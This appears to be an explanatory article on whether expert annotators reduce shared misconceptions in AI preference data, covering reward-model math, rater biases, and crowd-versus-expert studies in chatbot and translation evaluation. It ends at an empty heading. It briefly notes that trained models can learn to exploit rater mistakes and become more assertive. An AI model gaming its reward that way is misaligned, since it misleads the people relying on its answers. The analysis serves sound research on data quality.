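# Do domain-expert annotators reduce shared misconceptions in AI feedback data?

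## How raters' errors get into a reward model

Domain-expert annotators are people with training or professional experience in a subject, such as doctors, lawyers, physicists or programmers, whom AI developers pay to judge what a model writes about that subject. Developers use these judgments to train and test models. The alternative is to pay crowd workers, who are online raters not chosen for their knowledge of the subject. A doctor should catch medical mistakes that a layperson misses, but when a whole profession is wrong about something, its members tend to make the same mistake. Whether experts make the data more accurate depends on which errors they miss, which errors they introduce, and how training handles each kind.

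### From a choice between two answers to a score

Most of the judgments used in training are preference data, meaning records of which of two or more model answers a rater preferred. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook on the method, stresses that the winning answer is often only better than the alternatives shown. Both may be right or both wrong. Some developers let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers commonly train only on which answer won.

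Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these records to change the model's behaviour. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. First, raters rank possible answers. If several people ranked the same answers, the developer then combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Next, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that can score any answer, including answers no human has seen. Finally, the developer trains the original model to produce answers that score well. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but a rater's mistake still reaches the finished model.

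The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry rule, which links scores to choices. Write Δ for the score of the true answer minus the score of the false one. The rule sets the probability that a rater picks the true answer at

P(true answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

When the gap is zero, each answer is equally likely to be chosen, and when it is large and positive, the true answer is nearly always chosen. Lambert notes that only the difference between scores matters, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

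Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the true answer. The average penalty for a given gap is then −p·ln P − (1−p)·ln(1−P), where P is the probability above. The slope of that penalty with respect to Δ is simply P − p, so the penalty is lowest where P equals p. Solving for the gap gives

Δ = ln(p / (1−p)).

The reward model reproduces the raters' odds. If 80% of them prefer the true answer, its reward is higher than the false answer's by ln 4, or about 1.39. If only 20% do, its reward is lower by the same amount. The derivation does not depend on which answer is true. Real reward models only approximate this result, because they are trained on a limited number of comparisons and score millions of different answers with one set of parameters. They also generalize from one pair to similar pairs, so a developer who collects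 a single judgment per question still gets a kind of average over raters.

### Errors that voting removes, and errors it makes worse

Some errors are random, such as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button or misreads a sentence. Different people make these errors on different items, so extra raters cancel them out. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such raters, the majority is right 92% of the time.

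A shared error is one that most raters in a pool make in the same direction. Suppose a question touches a popular misconception, and each rater has only a 30% chance of getting it right. With three raters, the probability that all are right is 0.027 and the probability that exactly two are right is 0.189, so the majority is right only 22% of the time. With eleven raters, it is right 8% of the time. The eight extra raters cost the developer more and make the label less likely to be right, although the larger vote looks more convincing.

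Both results are instances of Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. As a group of independent voters grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely right than wrong, and almost certain to be wrong if each is more likely wrong than right. Coyne suggests that this reasoning can justify a simple majority label when raters give evidence about objective facts. But the justification has to hold for each item separately, because raters who are accurate on average can still be more likely wrong than right on some items.

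In a hypothetical pool of raters, each rater is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a misconception is common, for an average accuracy of 70%. A majority vote of three raters is right on about 76% of all the questions. Adding raters never raises that figure above 81%, and it settles at 80% as the group grows. This happens because a large group gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misconception questions wrong, so almost all the errors left in the data are shared.

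Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and biased in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Because harmfulness is partly a matter of values, these reversals do not show that the original majorities were mistaken about a fact, but they do count against treating inconsistency as random noise that averages out.

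### What experts might change

Three kinds of error matter here, and expertise could act on each of them differently.

A surface cue is a feature such as length, fluency or confidence that sways a rater without making the answer correct. Lambert lists several known biases of this kind in preference data, including preferences for longer answers, certain formatting and flattery. A cue can do harm even when it is unrelated to truth. Suppose raters pick the longer answer 70% of the time regardless of content, and longer answers are right as often as shorter ones. The correct answer then wins half the time, so the errors don't favour false answers, but they do favour longer ones, and the reward model learns to score the longer answer 0.85 higher. Experts might resist the cue because they can check the content, but they might also rely on it when they are in a hurry or judging a question just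 outside their specialty.

A lay misconception is a false belief, such as the idea that antibiotics cure colds, that is common among the public but rarer among people trained in the subject. The argument for hiring experts is strongest for these misconceptions, because professional training includes correcting them.

Professional training makes errors more likely when there is a field-wide false belief, meaning one that most trained members of a profession hold at the time. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, when a bacterium caused most of them. A layperson asked to choose between those explanations might have guessed, while a doctor would have chosen the wrong one, with support from textbooks.

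The score-gap formula shows how changing the raters affects the last two cases. The shares in this table are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. The last column gives the chance that two raters drawn from the same pool choose the same answer.

| Kind of item | Raters | Share preferring the true answer | Learned score gap | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay misconception | Lay | 0.4 | −0.41 | 52% |
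| Lay misconception | Experts | 0.8 | +1.39 | 68% |
| Field-wide false belief | Lay | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Field-wide false belief | Experts | 0.1 | −2.20 | 82% |

For the lay misconception, lay raters' labels train the reward model to favour the false answer slightly, while experts' labels train it to favour the true one. For the field-wide false belief, lay raters' labels give the model no preference between the answers, but experts' labels train it to favour the false one. The true answer's reward minus the false answer's is then −2.20, which corresponds to the false answer winning nine times in ten. Taking a majority vote before training strengthens this error. When three experts rate each item and their vote becomes a single label, the true answer wins only 2.8% of the time, and the gap widens to −3.55.

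A gap of zero can also do harm. When raters' choices carry no information about truth, other differences between the two answers can determine the score. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 project on building better preference data, offers some evidence for this. In its early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up spurious patterns such as pure text format. So lay raters who guess on a technical question may still push a model towards answers that look good. Later training makes these problems matter more, since models can learn to exploit whatever their raters get wrong.

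Experts' overall effect on a dataset depends on how many items of each kind it contains and on how the real shares compare with the made-up ones above, both of which have to be measured.

### Why agreement does not settle it

Developers rarely know the true answer to every item, so they often check their data by inter-rater agreement, the extent to which raters give the same judgment on the same item. Coyne considers this a natural check when raters supply evidence about facts, because agreement suggests that they are converging on some real standard. But raters may also agree because they all rely on a textbook that contains a mistake.

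Suppose two independent raters each pick the true answer with probability p. The probability that they agree, whether both are right or both are wrong, is p² + (1−p)², which is 82% for both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. Agreement can therefore mislead a developer comparing two pools of raters. In the table, replacing lay raters with experts raises agreement on the lay misconception, where experts improve the data, and raises it further on the field-wide false belief, where they make it worse. A developer who picked the pool with the higher agreement would pick the experts in both cases.

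More refined statistics have the same limitation. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, is (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Both quantities are calculated only from the raters' labels, so kappa would stay the same if every "true" became "false" and every "false" became "true". In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, James (2026) explains that agreement shows reliability, meaning that people apply a scheme consistently, but not whether they are measuring the right thing. James also warns that homogeneous groups of experts may agree closely while amplifying the biases they share.

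Low agreement can indicate vague instructions or a hard question. High agreement needs a check from outside the pool of raters, such as an outcome label based on what happened or what can be measured, or ratings from people whose training came from a different source. Adjudication, in which experts discuss an item until they agree, does not provide this check when all the experts learned the same thing.

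### From crowd workers to paid professionals

The older practice of using non-expert raters had a reasonable basis. James notes that combined labels from non-experts can be highly reliable for general tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, while fields such as law often need specialists who can apply technical concepts consistently. As developers ask models to draft legal briefs and solve research problems, more of the judging falls in these specialist fields. *Skywork-Reward-V2* points out that human raters may lack expertise in some of the maths and code they have to judge, and proposes using language models equipped with tools as an alternative to expensive experts.

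Many companies have chosen to pay for experts. In November 2025, Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) described the San Francisco start-up Mercor paying doctors and lawyers to train AI, and cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was working with former investment bankers. In January, Fortune (2026) put Mercor's payments to its experts at about $2 million a day. By August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Both totals come from Mercor. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. It also reported that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Lambert writes that "professional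 workforces" now produce the datasets behind the most popular language models. These prices and headcounts show how much developers want expert judgment, but they are little evidence of its accuracy.

Job ads for annotators use the word "expert" broadly. Fortune found Mercor advertising for bilingual experts at $10 an hour and finance experts at up to $150, as well as for soccer commentators and astronomers. Applicants submitted a form and did an interview with an AI system, and staff then reviewed the interview.

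Research papers set their own criteria for who counts as an expert. *Xpertbench* (2026), a collection of 1,346 professional tasks, recruited mainly researchers at leading universities and experienced practitioners, who had to pass an exam in their field and a trial task. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, required relevant education, professional experience and familiarity with language models. It accepted both early-career scientists with publications and lawyers with substantial practice. The experts in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) were copy-editors and writers with 15 to 30 years of experience.

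Many papers are vaguer about their annotators. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology, published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave some information about annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but mentioned training for the task in only 18.7%. When people coded a smaller sample by hand, expertise was among the categories they agreed on least, because the descriptions were so open to interpretation. Papers that used human judgments to evaluate models also reported less about their methods than papers that used them to build datasets.

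Even a strict entry test screens out only some misconceptions. A medical exam will exclude many people who think antibiotics cure colds, but it can't screen out a false belief that the examiners share, and a candidate who knows better will lose a mark. Long experience has a similar weakness as a criterion, because years in a profession expose people to its mistakes as they practice its skills.

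## Chatbot answers with planted errors, judged by crowd workers and by graduates

In *Style Over Substance*, an early experiment on this question, Wu and Aji (2023) gave the same flawed chatbot answers to crowd workers and to people with postgraduate degrees. They took 40 questions from a set of 80 that researchers were using to test chatbots, leaving out mathematics, coding, estimation, role-play and creative writing so that members of the public could judge the answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote twelve answers to each question, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor errors and one had about three major errors. The other two had no factual errors but were written to look like the work of English learners, one with spelling mistakes and the other with bad grammar.

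The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while the major ones were false claims and bad advice. When asked how to deal with stress, GPT-4 gave a minor-error answer that recommended meditation with an invented guide called John Zen, and a major-error answer that recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Wu and Aji checked all the answers by hand and edited those in which GPT-4 had not followed its instructions.

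Pairing each answer with every other answer to the same question, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers judged all of them. These workers lived in the United States and had each completed more than 5,000 earlier tasks, with a success rate of at least 99%. A team of 20 "experts" judged 200 of the comparisons, ten each. Team members needed at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, with no subject specified. Wu and Aji had also picked questions that required no special knowledge, so "graduates" describes these raters better than "experts".

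### Length against errors

Raters chose the better answer or declared a tie. Wu and Aji converted these choices into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. Each of the twelve kinds of answer starts at 1000 points. If kinds A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is the score A actually got. The order of the comparisons affects the result, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation with 10,000 random orders.

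This is the Bradley–Terry rule in different units. Multiplying an Elo gap by ln 10 / 400, or about 0.0058, gives the reward gap that a reward model would learn from the same choices.

The short correct answer is a useful baseline because a rater who cared only about truth would never rank a false answer above it. Crowd workers rated it at 970 and graduates at 1029. The table gives each long answer's rating and its expected score against the short correct answer, calculated from the formula. The expected score is the probability of winning if ties are split evenly.

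| Long answer | Crowd rating | Beats short correct answer (crowd) | Graduate rating | Beats short correct answer (graduates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 67% | 1162 | 68% |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 65% | 1137 | 65% |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 59% | 1024 | 49% |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 58% | 892 | 31% |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 60% | 1138 | 65% |
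| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 56% | 1108 | 61% |

Crowd workers preferred a long answer with several major factual errors to a short answer with none, while graduates preferred the short answer. A reward model fitted to the crowd workers' ratings would give the false answer 0.32 more reward than the true one, and a model fitted to the graduates' ratings would give it 0.79 less. Crowd workers also rated long answers with bad grammar slightly below long answers with major factual errors, whereas graduates rated the ungrammatical answers more than 200 points above the false ones.

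The graduates were no better than the crowd, though, when an answer contained only one minor error. Both groups preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short correct answer about 65% of the time, almost as often as they preferred a long answer with no errors. It took about three minor errors to cancel the graduates' preference for the answer that was 50 words longer.

Some of this preference is defensible, because a longer answer can be more useful, and Wu and Aji listed level of detail among the things that make an answer good. They therefore ran a second round in which raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, graduates still rated the long answer with one minor error at 1090 and the short correct answer at 1040, which corresponds to a 57% chance that the false answer wins. They rated the long correct answer at 1180, which corresponds to a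 69% chance of beating the short correct one, even though neither contained an error and raters could mark two answers as equally accurate. Length seems to have affected the graduates' judgments of accuracy as well as their preferences.

Each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the graduates' comparisons, which is a small sample. Wu and Aji defended this number by noting that the US Chess Federation considers 25 games enough to assess a player. But a win rate from 33 games has a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points, or roughly 60 Elo points between evenly matched opponents, so chance could explain much of a gap of 108 or 137 points between two ratings. The overall pattern is more convincing than any one gap, because the graduates' ratings fall at every step as the errors get worse, from 1162 to 892 for long answers and from 1029 to 832 for short ones.

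On the 200 comparisons that both pools judged, individual graduates and crowd workers agreed barely more often than they would by chance (Cohen's kappa 0.08). Each comparison went to only one graduate, so agreement among the graduates cannot be measured.

The experiment also doesn't show that education made the difference. The graduates spent about two minutes on each comparison, while crowd workers had to wait only 20 seconds before answering. Any attentive reader could have caught the error about ten cups of coffee. The planted errors were made up, and few were common misconceptions, so the experiment tested how carefully raters read and how well they resist surface cues. Its results can't be applied to doctors judging medical answers, where the false answer may be one that most laypeople would give.

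### Confident wording

Tone, like length, is a surface cue. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some answers, they added a hidden instruction to write authoritatively and persuasively, and for others, an instruction to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowd workers then marked each answer for factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rate, Hosking and colleagues carefully annotated 300 of the answers themselves.

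| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate when the wording was cautious, about a fifth when there was no instruction on tone, and less than a tenth when the wording was assertive. They reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Complex language had no such effect. Crowd workers reported an error rate of 4.4% for complex wording and 5.1% for simple wording.

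Confident wording therefore produces a shared error, which adding more crowd workers would not fix. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and let it affect all their other ratings. In an earlier part of the study, they showed raters some answers taken from a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less factual, yet raters also marked them down for factual accuracy. The researchers also found early signs that training on human feedback makes a model more assertive.

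Hosking and colleagues put the word "expert" in quotation marks for their own annotations and conceded that these were not strictly unbiased. They knew what they were testing, and they were language researchers with no special knowledge of the products or household tasks. Their counts also rest on roughly 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. The difference between 4.3% and 20.3% is too large to be explained by the small sample. As with the graduates, the researchers' most likely advantage is the time they took.

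### Experts with degrees in the subject

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, is closer to what developers now pay for. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), who used the dataset to train reward models in *ResponseRank*, report that the experts held a graduate degree in the relevant domain. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two groups.

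The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the items, so any "expert label" for those items depends on how the analyst resolves the disagreement. To avoid this problem, Jha looked at the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these items, counting ties, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 items.

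Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound, because raters agree more readily on easy items. But those 265 items make up only 2.5% of the full dataset. At least one pool was split on each of the remaining items, so whether those items count as reversals depends on the rule for settling split votes. Under the rules Jha tried, the share of items with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

Some reversals would appear even if the two pools were identical. Suppose all four raters came from one population in which 80% prefer the same answer. Any two of them both pick the popular answer with probability 0.64 and both pick the other with probability 0.04, so a pair is unanimous with probability 0.68. Two pairs are both unanimous with probability 0.68², or 0.462, and are unanimous for opposite answers with probability 2 × 0.64 × 0.04, or 0.051. The pairs would therefore prefer opposite answers on 11%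 of the items where both are unanimous. This is only an illustration, since the split on real items varies, but it means that the 9.2% can't all be attributed to expertise. Shuffling the "expert" and "crowd" labels among the four raters on each item would show how many reversals to expect by chance, but Jha reports no such test.

In a second dataset, a set of chatbot questions called MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts judged some of the same comparisons. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups were skilled, yet they chose opposite winners about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did, although the task and models were different.

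When the pools differ, the reason is often taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded the likely causes of disagreement between raters in a sample of MultiPref items, allowing more than one cause per item. Differences over length played a part in 38% of cases, and formatting and unclear requests in 20% each. Factual errors, invented content or broken output played a part in only 14%. If that share held for Jha's 265 reversals, about 37 of the 2,885 items would involve an error that one pool missed or weighed less heavily than the other, and neither pool would be wrong on most of the other reversals.

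MultiPref has no reference answers for scoring the two pools of annotators. A chemist who rejects an answer that crowd workers liked may have found a mistake in it, or may want more technical detail. Comparing the pools also can't reveal a false belief that both share.

### Stable rankings, unstable labels

Despite the reversals, Jha got the same ranking of the six models from either pool's votes, in both MultiPref and MT-Bench. A ranking averages over thousands of comparisons, so reversals for and against a model can cancel out. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the MultiPref models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, while one gap between neighbouring models was 11.1 points.

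The models' ranking was less secure than it looks. Another two adjacent models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimated a 38% chance that they would swap places. When Jha resampled the items, at least one of the six models changed rank in 28% of the samples. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the estimated chance of at least one change would be 86%, and with twenty it would be almost certain. The rankings on a public leaderboard with dozens of closely matched models could therefore depend on who did the rating.

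Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so an unchanged ranking gives little reassurance to a developer who wants to train one. Jha expects the differences between pools to affect reward models but did not train any to check. Jha did test LLM judges, which are language models that rate other models' answers in place of people. Developers often justify using such a judge by reporting how often it agrees with human raters, which depends on who the raters are.

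Jha ran three small open-weight judges, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on a sample of 2,500 MultiPref items, showing each judge every pair in both orders. Among items where a judge made the same choice both times, the three agreed with the crowd's majority 53.8%, 47.9% and 46.9% of the time, and with the experts' majority 46.9%, 42.7% and 43.2% of the time. Each judge therefore agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. When Jha used all the items, the gap shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it was within the margin of error.

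This is better evidence than the reversals that the pools differ. If experts and crowd workers were interchangeable, an outside judge should agree equally often with each. The pools may still differ in consistency rather than opinion, since any judge will agree less often with a pool whose votes are more erratic. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowd workers' preferences, but too little of the training data is public to check this. If Jha is right, agreement between an LLM judge and crowd workers would be weak evidence that either is correct, because the judge could have learned the crowd's mistakes along with its preferences.

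LLM judges also respond to surface cues. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors at 1206 and short correct answers at 1096. It sometimes preferred a long answer with major errors even when its written explanation identified the errors. The LLM judges in Jha's experiment changed their verdict on 24–45% of items when the two answers swapped places, a much larger effect than the lean towards the crowd.

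### Near-experts and deep experts

Someone with a graduate degree in computer science may still know little about a particular question in the field. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked whether knowing more about the specific topic changes a rater's judgments further. They studied the kind of report that AI research assistants write, with citations to the scientific literature, and hired five raters, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree.

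In the "near-expert" condition, four of the raters picked existing questions within or close to their own fields. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, such as their own past research, and judged reports that answered them. Each rater ranked three reports at a time. Hwang and colleagues broke these rankings into pairs and compared them with an LLM judge's scores.

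Near-experts' overall preferences matched the LLM judge on 65.0% of pairs, compared with 57.3% for deep experts. When Hwang and colleagues averaged the raters' scores for specific qualities instead, agreement was 66.7% for near-experts and 58.7% for deep experts. They conclude that an LLM judge can approximate a general researcher in the field but not a specialist in the topic.

These numbers support that conclusion only weakly. They come from 60 pairs in the near-expert condition and 75 in the deep-expert condition, and chance could produce a difference of 8 points in samples of that size. The two conditions also used different questions. In a larger round with randomly assigned questions, where raters were presumably furthest from their own subjects, agreement with the LLM judge was even lower, at 51.6%, so agreement did not fall steadily as questions got closer to the raters' expertise.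 On one specific quality, whether passages were irrelevant to the question, deep experts agreed with the LLM judge more often than near-experts did (54.7% of pairs versus 43.3%).

Hwang and colleagues got a clearer result from a follow-up on 151 passages where a rater and the LLM judge had disagreed about relevance. They showed the rater the judge's verdict, with its reasoning where available, and the rater could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts kept their own answers at similar rates, on only 15% to 17% of the passages. But near-experts switched to the judge's answer significantly more often, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective.

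If a developer shows raters an AI system's opinion while they work, raters a step away from their specialty may repeat the system's judgment, which the developer would then count as human expert feedback. It is unclear whether the near-experts who switched were correcting a mistake or accepting a plausible explanation, because there was no independent answer to check them against. The deep experts had written the questions, so they were good judges of which passages were relevant, but this did not especially protect them against a false belief common among researchers in their field.

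## Translations judged by crowd workers and by professional translators

Raters of translations can check the output against a source text, which raters of chatbot answers often lack. But this check is easy to skip because modern systems write fluently even when they get the meaning wrong. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a Chinese news report, where one system translated the Ullam festival in Hong Kong as the "2016 Python Cultural Festival". The phrase is good English, so a reader who can't read the Chinese, or doesn't look at it, has little reason to doubt it. Careful reading of the translation alone would not catch this error, though careful reading was enough to catch many of the errors that Wu and Aji planted in chatbot answers.

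### The 2018 claim of human parity

That translation came from a Microsoft system whose developers said it had matched professional translators on Chinese news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for human and machine translations. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who saw single sentences in random order. Careless rating makes parity easier to claim under this definition, because noisy scores make a real difference harder to detect.

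Toral, Castilho and colleagues (*Attaining the Unattainable?*, 2018) asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank a human translation and machine translations by Microsoft and Google. All five saw the sentences in their original order, with the neighbouring source sentences. On texts first written in Chinese, the human translation ranked 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's among the professionals and 0.38 points ahead among the researchers, on TrueSkill, a rating scale similar to Elo. Its lead over Google's weaker translation was 5.71 points among the professionals and 3.59 among the researchers. The researchers' gap was therefore nearly two-thirds of the professionals' for Google's system, where the difference in quality was obvious, but just over a third for Microsoft's, where it was subtle. This is consistent with translation training helping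 most with subtle faults.

Two professionals are a small sample. The two accounts of this experiment also differ on whether the researchers' preference for the human translation was statistically significant. Toral and colleagues marked it as significant, whereas Läubli and colleagues, reporting the same scores, marked it as not significant.

Läubli and colleagues also varied the context while using the same kind of rater. They asked professional translators which of two translations was more accurate, showing them either single sentences or whole articles. On single sentences, 49.5% of judgments favoured the machine and 41.4% the human, a difference that chance could explain. Microsoft's crowd workers had reached the same verdict. On whole articles, 37.0% favoured the machine and 52.0% the human, a statistically significant difference. Someone reading the whole festival story would have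 noticed that the system had called the same event "Ullambana" one sentence earlier.

### Marking each error

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger comparison at Google. They took 1,418 English passages and 2,000 Chinese passages from the news used in the 2020 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. They collected ten German translations of the English set and ten English translations of the Chinese set. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and the rest came from machine translation systems, including the competition's best.

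For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors with the whole document in view, and three of them worked on each passage. They highlighted the wrong words, chose a type of error, such as mistranslation or grammar, and graded its severity. A major error might mislead the reader, while a minor one was noticeable but did not change the meaning. They could record up to five errors per passage. Freitag and colleagues then calculated

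penalty = 5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors),

except that minor punctuation errors cost 0.1 and a hopelessly garbled passage cost 25. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and found that 5 gave stable rankings while still separating the systems. The scheme is a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an existing framework for classifying translation errors.

A separate group of six professionals per language pair gave each passage a single grade from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Crowd workers used the same scale, and both groups could see the whole document. The table compares some of the results with the competition's official ranking.

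| Translation | Official rank | Crowd grade (0–6) | Professional grade (0–6) | Error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English to German* | | | | |
| Human B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Machine with lowest penalty | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Machine with highest penalty | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| *Chinese to English* | | | | |
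| Human A | none | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| Machine with lowest penalty | 1 | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| Machine that the crowd graded highest | 8 | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |

In the official ranking, the human translations into German came first, fourth and last, while the professional translators who marked errors ranked them first, second and third. Among translations from Chinese, the only human translation with an official rank came last of nine, but the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. The official raters for that language pair were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human one instead of the Chinese source, so they did not need to know Chinese.

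Machine translations into German had an average penalty of 2.41, compared with 0.83 for the two ordinary human translations. Mistranslations accounted for nearly two-thirds of the difference. The gap was proportionally smaller for Chinese to English, at 5.33 for machine translations and 3.53 for human translations.

The German paraphrase was a deliberately free rewording of an existing translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers marked it down because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. If so, they are using literal wording as a surface cue. But the official raters, a mixture of researchers and translators, ranked the paraphrase last, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth, so the bias may not be limited to crowd workers.

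### Expertise or procedure

The professionals who marked errors differed from the official raters in skill, but they also used a finer scheme and, for Chinese, saw the source text. It is fairer to compare the two groups that used the 0–6 scale. On average, crowd workers rated the two ordinary German human translations 0.15 points above the best machine translation, while professionals rated them 1.08 points above it. For Chinese to English, crowd workers rated the best machine translation 0.05 points above the human average, while professionals rated it 0.29 points below.

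The crowd graded every German machine translation more than a point higher than the professionals did, but graded the best human translation only 0.15 points higher. Random noise alone would not explain this pattern, because it would pull grades towards the middle of the scale. Crowd workers shared a tendency to overlook flaws in the machine translations.

Error marking changed the results less than switching to professionals did. Professionals who gave a single grade ranked the systems in nearly the same order as those who marked errors, and both groups ranked every human translation above every machine system. Their scores for individual passages agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order, so the choice of method could still matter for a reward model.

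The professionals who used the simple scale differed from the crowd in more than expertise. Each professional graded about 7,000 German passages, compared with about 50 for the average crowd worker, so practice may have contributed to the difference in their ratings. Marking errors might have made crowd workers look more closely, but Freitag and colleagues didn't have any of them do it.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to supplying that missing comparison. Professional linguists and untrained bilinguals (Russian speakers with advanced English but no translation training) used the same scheme to mark errors in two Russian translations of each of 300 English passages. The untrained bilinguals saw the translations either side by side or one at a time. Popov and colleagues then compared each group's marks with those of two other professional linguists.

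| Raters | Errors found | Serious errors found | Same choice of better translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional linguists, side by side | 46.8% | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Untrained bilinguals, side by side | 39.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Untrained bilinguals, one at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 65.0% |

Professional training and the side-by-side layout each raised the share of errors found by 7.5 points. When the task was choosing the better translation, as in preference data, training added 7.3 points and the layout added 3.0. With only 300 pairs, the 3.0-point gain could easily be due to chance, and the 7.3-point gain is borderline. The comparison is also biased towards professionals, because a real error that the two reference linguists missed would count as a false alarm. Even so, a professional found fewer than half the errors that colleagues had marked.

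The competition's own raters, who used a simpler scheme, found only 12.3% of the errors, although 61.9% of their marks matched the professionals'. Their main failing was to miss errors, and haste may be part of the reason. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, compared three groups of raters on English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition:

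| Raters | Median time per passage | Errors marked | Major errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Bilinguals, no translation experience required | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators, finer scheme | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The first two groups used the same scheme, and Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter even more than the method. But the bilinguals took more than four times as long as the competition raters, so the extra time could explain the result equally well. The professionals marked hardly any more major errors than the bilinguals, and a higher count doesn't prove the extra marks were correct.

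None of these experiments varied skill, context and time independently. The two comparisons that come closest to isolating skill, Freitag's simple scale and the side-by-side marking in Russian, both favour professionals, so expertise probably accounts for part of the gain. But the experiment with whole articles shows that professionals can lose their advantage when the procedure doesn't let them see the evidence they need.

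### Error marking in 2025 and 2026

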